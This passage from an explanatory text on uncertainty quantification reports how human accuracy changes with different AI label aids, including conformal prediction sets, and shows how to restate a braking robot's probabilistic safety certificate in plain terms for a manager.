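| Help given | All images | Hard, corrupted images with large sets |
|---|---|---|
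| None | 41% | 52% |
| Model's first choice | 63% | 41% |
| Ten most likely labels, with scores | 64% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 66% | 51% |

Overall, conformal sets were only slightly better than the model's first choice. In the last column, the sets contained the correct label for 90% of the images, yet people did no better with them than without help, probably because the sets averaged 91 labels. Set size also mattered for hard images without corruption, where accuracy was 74% with the smaller sets and 53% with the larger ones. The two fixed-length lists reduced accuracy in the last column because they usually left out the correct label and people relied on them anyway.

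A related danger is that requiring people to choose from a machine's set of labels may make their decisions worse, according to earlier work described in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026). Operators should therefore be free to pick a label outside the set. A report on such a system also needs to give the typical size of the sets, with a separate figure for hard cases. A certificate for a braking margin should state how wide the margin is, because a robot that stops 10 metres early is safe but may be useless.

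### Rewriting "safe with 99% probability"

Suppose the engineers in the braking example also made 20 test stops on wet floors, and the robot touched the obstacle in 8. They did not test how the robot reacts when a person steps into its path after it has started to brake. The table gives the facts behind the original sentence.

| What the manager needs | Answer for this controller |
|---|---|
| Event | The robot touches the obstacle it is braking for |
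| Unit | One stop; about 50 stops a day |
| Certified rate | At most 1 contact in 100 stops, with 95% confidence over the test data |
| Evidence | 299 test stops on dry floors in spring |
| Conditions of use | Dry floor, brakes in the same state as in the tests, unchanged software |
| Doubt about the assumptions | 10% chance that working stops differ from test stops (engineers' judgement) |
| If the floor is wet | Contact in 8 of 20 test stops |
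| Not assessed | People who step in front of the robot while it is braking |

For the manager, the engineers could write:

"We are at least 85% certain that, on dry floors and with well-maintained brakes, the robot will touch an obstacle in at most 1 in 100 stops on average. At 50 stops a day, that could mean an average of one contact every two days. The calculation alone gives 95% certainty, but we used our judgement to lower it to 85% because we have tested the robot in only one season. We recommend parking the robot when the floor is wet, because it hit the obstacle in 8 of 20 wet tests. We don't know how likely it is to hit a person who steps in front of it while it is braking, so we recommend keeping people out of its aisle until we have tested that. Any change to the software, brakes or floor will require a new assessment."
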